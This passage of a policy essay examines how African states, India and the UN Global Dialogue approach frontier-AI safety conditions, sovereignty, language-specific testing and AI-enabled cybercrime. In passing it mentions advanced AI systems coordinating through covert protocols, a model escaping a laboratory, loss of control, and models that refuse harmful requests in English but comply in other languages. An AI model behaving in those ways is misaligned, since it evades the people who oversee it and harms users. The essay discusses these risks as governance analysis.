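The AU is far more definite about foreign dependence. It lists influence from AI built outside Africa as a threat to national sovereignty. It complains that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, and notes that the continent has 1.8% of the world's large data centres. It argues that investment should come mainly from African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", yet it also asks foreign partners for money, expertise and data. These positions are compatible if the AU's fear is of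 relying on a supplier it cannot replace. An export-side condition would increase that fear, because a state that lost its certificate could also lose its chips or models.

The AU has no general objection to foreign rules. It wants safety and security standards for AI across the continent but does not specify who should write them. It tells governments to consider best practice from inside and outside Africa, citing the EU's AI Act and Canadian and British frameworks as examples. It also proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies. This is the strategy's closest equivalent to the licences that Trager and colleagues want for frontier models, although the AU sets no computing threshold and does not explain whether the board could refuse an application. A board with real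 powers might be useful to small states, because a club could assess one regional regulator instead of demanding a separate one from each state.

The AU complains mostly that Africans are underrepresented in forums on AI governance, most of which rich countries host. It says travel is expensive, news of the events often doesn't reach the right people, and some of the discussion is too technical for the officials who might attend. Many of the Africans who do play a central part are experts who have emigrated. The AU wants to train diplomats, agree on common African positions before big events and use its seat in the G20. The founders of a safety club could pay for travel and briefings at very little cost, so they would find it hard to justify leaving African governments out.

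### From Kigali to the appointments of 2026

Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on AI on 4 April 2025, at the first Global AI Summit on Africa. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text and a list of signatories, which omits three AU members, including Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The guiding principles begin with the word "sovereignty". The signatories promised "sovereign" computing centres for every region of the continent, a $60 billion AI fund, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. The fund is to draw on public, private and philanthropic money, but the signatories named no contributors.

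The declaration contains much less about safety. It requires safeguards to prevent harm and protect privacy, and a panel of African scientists is to study AI's risks and benefits. The preamble refers to the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, where governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI, but the declaration makes no commitment on frontier models.

The speeches in Kigali had the same emphasis. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the AU Commission, described how the AU was helping its members. An African Union (2025) press statement lists seven tasks, one of which is protection, through laws against bias and misuse. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, told the opening session that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player", as Ochieng (2025) reports in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*.

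The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, has also taken up AI. In 2024 it set up an advisory group on AI with one member for each of the AU's five regions, and on 16 April 2026 it held a ministerial meeting on AI. According to Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism*, the Council called for rules that suit local conditions and respect the laws of war and "meaningful human control". It also wanted African states to coordinate their positions before global negotiations.

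A week later, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, was announced as the AU's Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, ENA reported in *PM Abiy Appointed AU Champion for AI and Digital Health* (2026). In its message, the AU praised him for presenting AI as a tool for sovereignty, efficiency and inclusive growth. It also mentioned his advocacy of "strategic autonomy", according to iAfrica, a news site.

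Africa is a long way from that autonomy. It generates 3% of the world's electricity and 600 million of its people have none, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The continent depends on American, Chinese and European companies and on data centres in the Middle East. The institute, an African research organisation, reports that some policymakers and experts complain the AU is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. The complaint is reasonable for rules on training large models, since there is little in Africa for them to apply to. It is weaker for rules on how foreign models behave once Africans use them, because governments everywhere regulate imported products.

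### What thirteen governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to establish what African governments care about when they discuss AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements made by ten governments and the AU from 2023 to 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. The collection was too small and varied for software that sorts texts by topic, so they read every document in full and coded it by hand. They rated each strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and detail on institutions and enforcement. They classified the public statements by whether they mainly promoted growth, stressed governance or combined the two.

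All fourteen strategies put development first and got the top rating for it. Six of the thirteen national strategies rated low for attention to safety, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's rated high. Nine countries and the AU appear in both sets of documents, so their written plans can be compared with their public statements.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in public statements |
|---|---|---|
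| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

In four of the nine countries, safety gets less attention in public statements than in the strategy. South Africa is the only one where it gets more. Iluobe and Selvan caution that strategies often promise more than a government can soon deliver, so the public statements may be a better guide to leaders' priorities. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is now the AU's champion for AI and said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

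Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" from "structural" safety. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, biased software, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks grow as AI becomes more capable. A few states or companies might gain too much power, democratic oversight might weaken, or advanced systems might pursue goals that harm people. Iluobe and Selvan found that nearly all attention to safety went to proximate risks, chiefly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. A high rating for safety reflects the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management in general, so readers can infer little from it about a government's view of catastrophic risk.

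Only Morocco scored high on safety in both sets of documents, and it was the only government whose statements did not also score high on development. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that it emphasises the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. They do not quote the Moroccan texts, so it is hard to judge how much of this emphasis concerns catastrophe. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a report by Morocco's National Human Rights Council calling for "Human Rights by Design", which would make developers build protection for citizens into their systems. That standard is demanding, but it mainly concerns rights rather than catastrophe.

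The ratings are rough. Iluobe and Selvan do not report how often two people coding the same text would agree. In their discussion, they group Ethiopia with the countries that focus heavily on adoption, yet they rate its strategy above South Africa's for safety. They also had to leave out some material because of language. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the governments that have thought most about AI.

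Their idea of structural risk is also very broad, covering both loss of control over advanced AI and technological dependence. They find that African governments pay little attention to either. This finding is convincing for loss of control but less so for dependence, which the AU and the Kigali signatories discuss at length under the name of sovereignty.

### One African member

Segun and colleagues, 25 researchers and practitioners mostly at African institutions, asked what African states could do about AI safety. They drew on the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Its researchers looked for work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in government frameworks, government actions and the activities of groups outside government. They found at least one example in 11 of the 41 African countries surveyed (26.8%).

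Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories, and some of that was a passage in its digital master plan about the need for a future AI strategy. The survey ended in November 2023, before South Africa published its draft policy framework and the AU adopted its strategy, so the situation is probably a little better now. Governments also have some laws to build on. By Segun and colleagues' count, 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

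Equipment is a harder problem, because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Safety institutes elsewhere run large automated tests on frontier models, but Segun and colleagues point out that African groups struggle to do so without more computing power. This could trap a state that a safety club had turned away, since the club would withhold advanced chips until the state showed it could supervise frontier AI, and the state would need some of those chips to train its supervisors.

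No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute when Segun and colleagues wrote. The international network of such institutes had ten members: the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. All except Kenya had their own institutes. Kenya took part through Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology. Iluobe and Selvan still count only one African participant in 2026. The lack of an institute evidently did not disqualify Kenya, so it cannot by itself explain why Nigeria, Ghana and Morocco are absent. Membership could matter a good deal if governments adopted the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, under which safety institutes would set the computing threshold for everyone.

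Thigo complained about this in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders introduced there as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. He called the new network "timely but also late", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He said that Kenya was the only Global South country in the existing network, and that it was not acceptable for a system to leave out the people who often bore the brunt of AI.

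He wanted more than additional seats. He argued that whoever designs a safety test decides which risks to measure and what counts as safe performance, and that a handful of institutions should not have that power. He also wanted more people trained to attack models to find their faults, more computing power for researchers, and tests that suit local languages and cultures. He added that researchers in poorer countries often have to examine models from the outside, without the access needed for a proper evaluation. He suggested regional branches, a yearly exercise in attacking models, and a Global South report on AI safety.

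The founders of the new network are research and civil society groups, including India's Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works. The Indian government's AI programme has promised support. The founders announced five projects for the first year, none of which is about weapons or loss of control. One will build tests in many languages, and another will classify the harms AI does to women so that people can report them. The others are about public purchasing of AI, better methods of evaluation (starting with effects on jobs) and AI tools for doctors.

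At the launch, Rachel Sibande, a Malawian who works on AI for the Gates Foundation, gave an example of what such tests might catch. A pregnant woman tells a health chatbot, in her own language, that her waters have broken. Translated word for word into English, her message means that she has thrown away water, and a model that takes the idiom literally will miss her urgent need to get to a clinic. A laboratory in London or San Francisco could test that model thoroughly for help with biological weapons without finding this failure.

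### Different interests or too few officials

Foreign safety conditions could draw staff away from such cases. Suppose that a club would let Malawi's clinics keep using a foreign model only if the government set up an office to inspect frontier training runs. Malawi has no such runs, and the office would need the same technically trained officials that the health ministry needs to test its chatbots. Segun and colleagues warn more broadly that, as powerful states concentrate on the technical side of safety, global rules may overlook the social and economic effects to which Africa is more vulnerable. In Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026), Hermela Brook complains that people in Washington, Beijing and Brussels write most of the rules, and that African states absorb the results without having shaped them.

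Iluobe and Selvan agree that this is happening, and see it as a reason for African governments to pay more attention to structural risks. Countries are now choosing their infrastructure, standards and regulatory partners, and these choices are hard to reverse. A government that waits until it is richer to address the subject may find that others have already set the rules. Iluobe and Selvan call the result "governance dependency", which would add to dependence on foreign technology. They also argue that safety matters now, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already occurring.

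They are probably right that absent governments will have less influence. But their argument supports helping to write the rules, and it gives no reason to accept a standard that others have already written. Some of their evidence also supports the critics. Research they cite found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where electricity, languages and state capacity differ. A club that imposed such evaluations could increase governance dependency without making people in African countries much safer.

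The present priorities also partly reflect foreign influence. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that large technology companies influence which issues governments take seriously, and that this helps push safety aside. UNESCO gave the AU technical support with its strategy. British and Canadian public money paid for the work of Segun and colleagues, which nevertheless dealt mostly with elections, fraud, jobs and the environment. Foreigners have influenced both the enthusiasm for AI and the worry about it, so an idea's origin is a poor test of whether it serves African interests.

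Limited capacity surely explains some of the low attention to catastrophic risk. The AU attributes its own absence from global forums mostly to a lack of money, information and expertise. Iluobe and Selvan add that disinformation and privacy breaches have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, whereas a minister worried about loss of control would struggle to turn that concern into policy.

But capacity cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2023 index of AI readiness that the AU cites, the five highest-ranked countries in the region were Mauritius, South Africa, Rwanda, Senegal and Benin. Iluobe and Selvan rate Rwanda's strategy medium-high on safety but those of Senegal and Benin low. General readiness is only a rough measure of the ability to assess frontier AI, but if capacity were decisive, one would expect a smaller gap between the ratings for Rwanda and Senegal. The Kigali declaration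 is better evidence. Its signatories could have assigned their proposed $60 billion fund to any purpose, and they chose infrastructure, companies, skilled workers and research. They wanted the resulting AI economy to be "safe", but they earmarked nothing for testing frontier models. The network launched in New Delhi also started with other problems, even though it had experts and government backing.

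A government can also leave a danger to others even if it considers that danger serious. Senegal can do very little about a training run in California but can do something about fraud in Dakar, so its officials could sensibly work on the fraud even if they thought the training run more dangerous. The AU's strategy fits this reading fairly well, since it assigns existential risk to global debates and familiar harms to national policy. A government that reasoned this way might well welcome strict rules for American and Chinese developers and still ask why it should pay for its own regulator.

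Low official attention probably reflects both different interests and scarce capacity, but nobody can tell from speeches how much each contributes. Neither Iluobe and Selvan nor Segun and colleagues asked officials how they would respond to a particular condition, with its benefits and drawbacks spelled out. Officials' answers might change if they learned that AI-enabled attacks threatened their hospitals and banks more than they had supposed, or if someone else paid for the inspectors.

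African institutions do not object in principle to using a market to change how companies behave. The AU wants regulatory standards for the AI that governments buy, and the Africa-first policy would favour local sellers. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, said at the New Delhi launch that public purchasing could give poorer countries a way to shape the market. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said there that companies currently face no penalty for being unsafe. A ministry in Lilongwe is too small a customer to impose a penalty alone. If several African governments agreed on the same tests for medical chatbots and refused to buy any that failed, they would have their own market access condition, aimed at a danger they had chosen to address.

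## India's objections and the New Delhi summit

India could set such a condition on its own. It has 1.4 billion people, a large technology industry and a market that foreign AI companies want to enter. So far it has preferred voluntary commitments, and since 2023 it has helped shift international discussion from the dangers of frontier AI towards access and use. It has also long resisted standards written by others. It never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, it challenged an American import ban on shrimp at the WTO, and it objects to the EU's carbon charge on imports.

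### From Bletchley Park to the guidelines

In November 2023, at a summit in England, India was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. It attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the declaration in which the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to build a network of AI safety institutes.

Chaudhuri (2024), who then ran the research centre Carnegie India, described in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* how Indians disagreed about whether India should have its own AI safety institute. Some thought that an institute on India's terms would encourage other developing countries to follow and would keep rich countries from dominating global norms. Others feared a new bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering it only because "the West" wanted it to. Chaudhuri also spoke to people who had negotiated a declaration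 under India's chairmanship of an alliance of 29 countries, and who considered access to computing at least as important as safety.

India announced its institute in 2025, as the first camp wanted, but on terms the second could accept. It does research, tests systems and drafts standards, but leaves enforcement to existing regulators.

The fullest official statement of India's position is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran et al., 2025), which came in November 2025 from a committee that the IT ministry had appointed. One of its seven principles, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It wanted regulators to govern the uses of AI instead of the underlying technology, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they proved necessary.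 The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) nevertheless announced that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", a strong description given that they rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

With this approach, India would not be certified under Trager and colleagues' plan, which requires states to license the developers of large models. The guidelines allow licences, but to introduce them the government would have to reverse its general preference.

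The committee took loss of control more seriously than its slogan suggests, listing it among six categories of risk and warning that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It recommended human review of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to follow. These precautions are sensible for a bank or power company in India, but they would do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

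Another of the six categories, systemic risk, includes disruption to the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. By that definition, a foreign safety rule that cut off India's chips would itself be an AI risk. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, complained in his foreword that "a few global players" control computing, data and models. India is therefore subsidising access to chips and building a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation chips for "sovereign and strategic" purposes.

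### What governments and companies signed in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the first in a developing country. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's AI programme and helped to organise the summit, said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion. But he argued that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley Park and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

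Sources differ on how many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, partly because some joined late. The official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported 91 countries and organisations in total. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, counts 92 countries plus the same two organisations. In one of the essays, Tejas Bharadwaj compares the declarations from all four summits.

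| Summit | References to AI safety | Countries endorsing | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 | Endorsed |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 | Endorsed |

The words "risk" and "harm" are also missing from the New Delhi text. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". They do not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the testing of models before release.

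The fall from 15 references to none suited the United States at least as well as Bangladesh or Kenya, so it should not be read simply as the developing world's verdict on AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Both countries signed in New Delhi after declining to sign in Paris.

On access, the governments recognise the importance of making "AI resources" more affordable so that all countries can develop and use AI. They "take note of" a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which, by Carnegie India's count, only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed. The declaration does not mention chips or computing, the resource that Indian negotiators had ranked alongside safety, and nobody promised funding or continued sales.

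The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the few pages of the New Delhi Declaration. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* reports that officials said this was deliberate and should encourage more countries to take part, especially developing ones. It probably did, but governments gave up nothing by signing, so the long list of endorsers is poor evidence of what any of them would accept in a binding agreement on safety or access.

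Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which were more specific. They promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to test their models better in neglected languages and cultural settings. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, they will work with governments and local groups on the necessary datasets and benchmarks. These promises are also voluntary, so they give India no power over a company that sells a model in the country after finding it unreliable in Tamil.

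### Frontier risk and the harms Indians already face

The most common Indian complaint about the Bletchley agenda is that it distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Ravindran and colleagues asked regulators to prioritise "real and present harm", such as fake sexual images of women and recommendation software that exploits children. They also warned that AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help people get around India's ban on sex selection, a risk that a safety institute in London is unlikely to have on its agenda.

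Frontier risk could crowd out such problems because both need officials' attention, and the committee itself describes India's regulatory capacity as limited. They may also compete for space on the agendas of international meetings. The New Delhi summit was a useful test of this, because the organisers had reduced frontier risk to a minor topic. The declaration still contains nothing on fake images, sex selection or discrimination. The Tribune's *India's AI ambition faces structural limits* noted that India's 5.8 million technology service workers, whose entry-level jobs are among the most exposed to AI, had no organised presence in the summit's main forums. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, found that inviting people from all walks of life had not led to more discussion of rights, privacy and equality. Catastrophic risk can hardly have displaced these subjects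 from the declaration, which omits it too. A better explanation is that nearly 90 governments had to agree on the wording.

The committee wants an Indian risk framework based on evidence of actual harm, supported by a national database of AI incidents. That should work well for fraud and fake images, which happen often enough to count, but not for a disaster that has never happened. Abhishek Singh's remark has the same flaw, because even if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the world would still have about a 90% chance of getting through two years without one. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned earlier in the month of the summit that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

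Some Indian authors want their country to do more about frontier AI. In the Carnegie India collection, Konark Bhandari takes up an argument by other Carnegie scholars that countries such as India may suffer AI's harms, enjoy few of its benefits and face adversaries armed with frontier systems. He wants India to make itself indispensable to part of the chip supply chain, such as the packaging and testing of processors, so that it has something to bargain with before the terms get worse. Bharadwaj thinks governments have spent long enough identifying risks and should now negotiate a mechanism to deal with them. He suggests an international institution, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models on everyone's behalf. This would partly resolve the conflict over staff, because poorer states would not each have to build a frontier-testing office.

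### Tests built in English

Charukeshi Bhatt, also at Carnegie India, explains how a model can fail in a language its developers neglected. A model trained mainly on a few languages has not learned the meanings and habits of reasoning of the others, so it answers a farmer's question in one of those others using patterns from the languages that dominated its training. The answer may be fluent but wrong, and a farmer who cannot check it will not notice. Bhatt thinks questions about farming or local law are especially risky. Digitised text can also mislead, since much of it comes from official documents that everyday speakers of the language find alien.

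This is the best supported of the Indian objections, and the companies largely conceded it when they signed the commitments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, called the promise to test in more languages "especially important for the Global South", according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). For a safety club, part of the problem is false confidence. A hospital in Chennai might take a foreign certificate as proof that a model was safe for its patients when nobody had tested it in Tamil.

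But the objection applies more to tests of a model's safeguards than to tests of its capabilities. Testers can find out in English whether a model can break into the software that runs a power grid, and an attacker can also write in English. A model might, however, refuse a dangerous request in English and comply with the same request in Marathi, so even a laboratory concerned only with catastrophe has reason to test in Indian languages. The objection therefore supports adding tests to a safety standard and having Indians help design them, but it does not justify India rejecting testing as a condition of trade.

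India can contribute open datasets in dozens of Indian languages, which its Bhashini programme built with volunteers supplying much of the material. The government could also go further than voluntary commitments. Ravindran and colleagues expect that some voluntary measures will become mandatory as the industry matures, and they want extra safeguards in sensitive fields such as health. If India barred medical chatbots that failed a test in the patient's language, small foreign developers could complain about the cost much as Indian exporters complain about Europe's rules.

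### Safety rules and incumbents

The third objection is that safety rules protect the companies already in the lead. The committee wanted to spare a young industry "burdensome regulations", though it did not make this accusation outright. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, but a fifth from an Indian start-up with sales of $10 million. The government is supporting four start-ups that are building Indian models, and covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, but a heavy licensing regime could cancel out that help.

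How true this is depends on the threshold. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, India's planned cluster of 3,000 chips would reach Trager and colleagues' threshold of 10^24 operations in about ten days, but would need more than two and a half years to reach Belfield's 10^26. The higher threshold would burden the leading companies but not Indian start-ups, at least until they had far more computing power.

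A lack of rules can also protect incumbents. In CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, the policy specialist James Görgen argues that the New Delhi Declaration legitimises self-regulation by the same companies whose power it should have challenged. The Tribune found it odd that leading AI firms at the summit called for international coordination while the American government refused it. These firms may have been asking for rules they could easily afford, but whatever their motive, their support doesn't settle whether a particular rule is good.

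Conditions on chip exports are harder to defend. A start-up can borrow money to pay for an audit, but it can't train a large model without chips. If a club withheld chips from India until its regulators had passed inspection, American companies would keep their lead in the meantime, whatever the club's motives. To be defensible, the conditions would need to allow ordinary sales during the inspection or guarantee Indian firms access to computing elsewhere.

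### Whose interests India represented

Indian officials present their approach as a model for others. Ravindran and colleagues thought it could benefit the Global South, which they describe as home to most of the world's population. Vaishnaw said the commitments put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next.

Görgen, who writes with Brazil in mind, disagrees. He points out that the declaration contains no provision for technology transfer and no remedy when companies take data from developing countries without paying. It does not even mention developing countries. Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, complains that civil society had no platform to match the closed government meetings and the invitation-only sessions for chief executives. In his view, India used the summit to attract investment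 from companies it had often criticised, and missed a chance to build an alliance of poorer states. The investment announced came to more than $200 billion.

On 20 February, during the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and the minerals needed to make them. Existing members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel (Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, the Americans' message was that complete technological independence is unrealistic but "strategic autonomy" is achievable, and "America wants to help". Görgen reports that members can expect American diplomats to help them buy advanced chips, and that Brazil is outside the group.

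Pax Silica sets no AI safety standard for its members, but like a safety club, it gives them better access than outsiders, and India evidently doesn't object to that in principle. Joining was a reasonable bargain from India's point of view, and Bhandari calls it a good start. But it weakens India's claim to speak for countries that have no prospect of an invitation. A Zambian government that wants chips on equal terms with everyone else now has somewhat different interests from India's.

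Other large developing countries also see things differently from India. According to Görgen, President Lula of Brazil was reluctant to sign the declaration because it left out the United Nations, and Brazil endorsed it only at the last minute. Mishra adds that Brazil wants rights-based rules and clearer duties for big technology companies, while India's approach is closer to the American one. Only 12 African states, not including Nigeria or South Africa, are on the official list of endorsers, compared with 52 for the Kigali declaration a year earlier. With so few African endorsers, India can't be shown to have had Africa's support. The absent states didn't necessarily disagree, though, because some may not have sent anyone with authority to sign.

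India represents poorer states most convincingly on language. Its complaint about English-language tests is almost the same as the one Philip Thigo and Rachel Sibande made about African languages. Its objection to licensing is more particular to India, which has start-ups and a large pool of chips to protect. Malawi, by contrast, has little to license and more to gain from strict controls on companies elsewhere.

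### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

Unlike summits with a host and a guest list, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every state. The UN General Assembly created it in 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Safety was thus back on the agenda in the forum where poor countries have the most seats, five months after it disappeared from the New Delhi declaration.

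Giving developing countries seats does not give them expertise. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said in Geneva that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and help set standards. Wang and Chen (2026) report his remarks for Chinese state media in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, along with his praise for China's efforts to fill the gap. He has an interest in saying so, but Segun and colleagues found much the same lack of capacity in Africa.

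Three days before the meeting, two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), told the Dialogue what they wanted from it. They described the present course of AI as neocolonial, and put the share of the world's AI data centre capacity held by a few American and Chinese companies at more than 90%. They made five demands:

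- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a fair return
- common but differentiated responsibilities in international cooperation on AI
- an end to corporate impunity in the supply of data and AI
- rules on data that deliver global equity
- investment in public computing for the whole world.

None of these is a demand for protection from catastrophic AI or an objection to it. The second, common but differentiated responsibilities, could serve as a principle for designing a safety club. It is a rule from climate diplomacy under which every state has duties, but the richest states, which did most to cause the problem, have the heaviest. Applied to frontier AI, it would put licensing, testing and most of the expense on the United States and China. Other states would have only the lighter duties suggested earlier for countries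 with few chips. As for the demand for public computing, The Tribune mentions an estimate that $3 billion could give developing countries meaningful access, which is small compared with the investment announced in New Delhi.

The Dialogue can't impose any of this. Its first cycle produced an 18-page summary by the two chairs. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the forum's main virtue, its legitimacy, comes from every country taking part on formally equal terms, which is also why it struggles to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Lucia Velasco, a researcher at Oxford, told Transformer before the Indian summit that an AI superpower would have little incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. She and her co-authors have proposed a small group of leading states and companies to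 deal with advanced AI, and a broader track on how the technology can serve the public. That might produce agreements faster, but most developing countries would take part only in the discussions of AI's benefits.

The United States delegation in New Delhi strongly disagreed with any mechanism for global governance of AI, according to Bharadwaj, and argued for national policy instead. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, told other governments to pursue "a sovereign AI capability for your country now". For most of them, that means buying American or Chinese chips on conditions that Washington or Beijing can change without UN approval. The American position also makes a formal safety club less likely for now and leaves Washington free to set terms with each buyer separately.

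The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are to seek common understandings on the main priorities. A government that wanted to put safety conditions on AI trade could circulate its draft there and hear from nearly every state the conditions would affect. It would not have to change the draft, but it would at least have consulted those states before the terms were final.

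## How exposed poorer states are to dangers from frontier AI

Defenders of safety conditions have an answer to the imperialism charge that doesn't depend on who drafted the rules. They argue that harms from frontier AI cross borders, and that poorer states cope badly with large shocks and have little power over the companies that build the models. Rules that bind those companies would therefore protect poorer states, even those whose governments never asked for the rules and, like most of the African governments described earlier, put other risks first.

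Any of these steps could fail. Cyberattacks are a good test of the first two because they happen every day and police keep some record of them. Disease is harder to judge. No known epidemic was started with the help of AI, so the evidence has to come from natural outbreaks.

### Attacks across borders

Online fraud rarely stays in one country. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) explains that evidence of a single theft may lie with a mobile-money company, a bank, a phone network and a cryptocurrency exchange in several jurisdictions. Between June and August 2025, police from 18 African countries and Britain arrested 1,209 people and recovered $97.4 million in a joint operation called Serengeti 2.0.

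AI models cross borders just as easily. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) summarises a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on people who had used them for cyberattacks, surveillance and political influence. These users included state propaganda bodies, criminals and commercial firms, and the case studies included Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan and Mali. Anthropic could close the accounts, which a ministry in Bangui or Bamako had no power to do.

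Attacks also start in poorer countries. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* describes criminals in southern Africa who use fraudulent emails to steal from companies in the United States and Europe. In the same survey, 72% of countries reported scam centres on their territory. A licensing office for frontier models would not close these centres, so their governments owe foreigners police work and quick help with evidence instead.

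INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI plays a part in 55% of the cybercrime reported in Africa. The figure covers crimes such as automated phishing, faked voices and images, and invented identities. Criminals can do much of this with older or open-weight models that nobody can now withdraw, so the figure does not measure harm from frontier AI. Rules on the most capable models would matter more for rarer and more serious attacks, such as those on power grids or widely used software.

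### Which countries lose most

INTERPOL sent its survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim was about $5,500 in both years. Either criminals reached more people without taking more from each, or more victims came forward. INTERPOL estimates the true damage in 2025 at $5 billion or more, about ten times what victims reported, so the rise in reports is weak evidence of how much crime rose.

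Some of the attacks hit services that whole populations rely on. In August 2025, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, halted cargo clearance at Nigeria's major ports and led to an estimated $18 million in storage fees. That month, a suspected ransomware attack also compromised the systems that monitor Uganda's national grid, though the operator restored service from backups.

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) expect AI risks to fall hardest on states with few resources to absorb a shock. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $700 billion. INTERPOL's findings support their point about limited resources, since 90% of African countries told it in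 2025 that their police or prosecutors needed significant improvement.

The evidence does not fit the stronger claim that the poorest countries are the most exposed. South Africa, one of Africa's richer countries, accounted for 92% of the ransomware that the security company TrendAI detected on the continent. That share is partly an effect of measurement, since TrendAI detects ransomware only on machines it monitors, and INTERPOL attributes the low numbers in Central Africa to underreporting. But part of the difference is probably real, because criminals target businesses that are online and able to pay, and ransomware cannot affect records that a district hospital keeps on paper.

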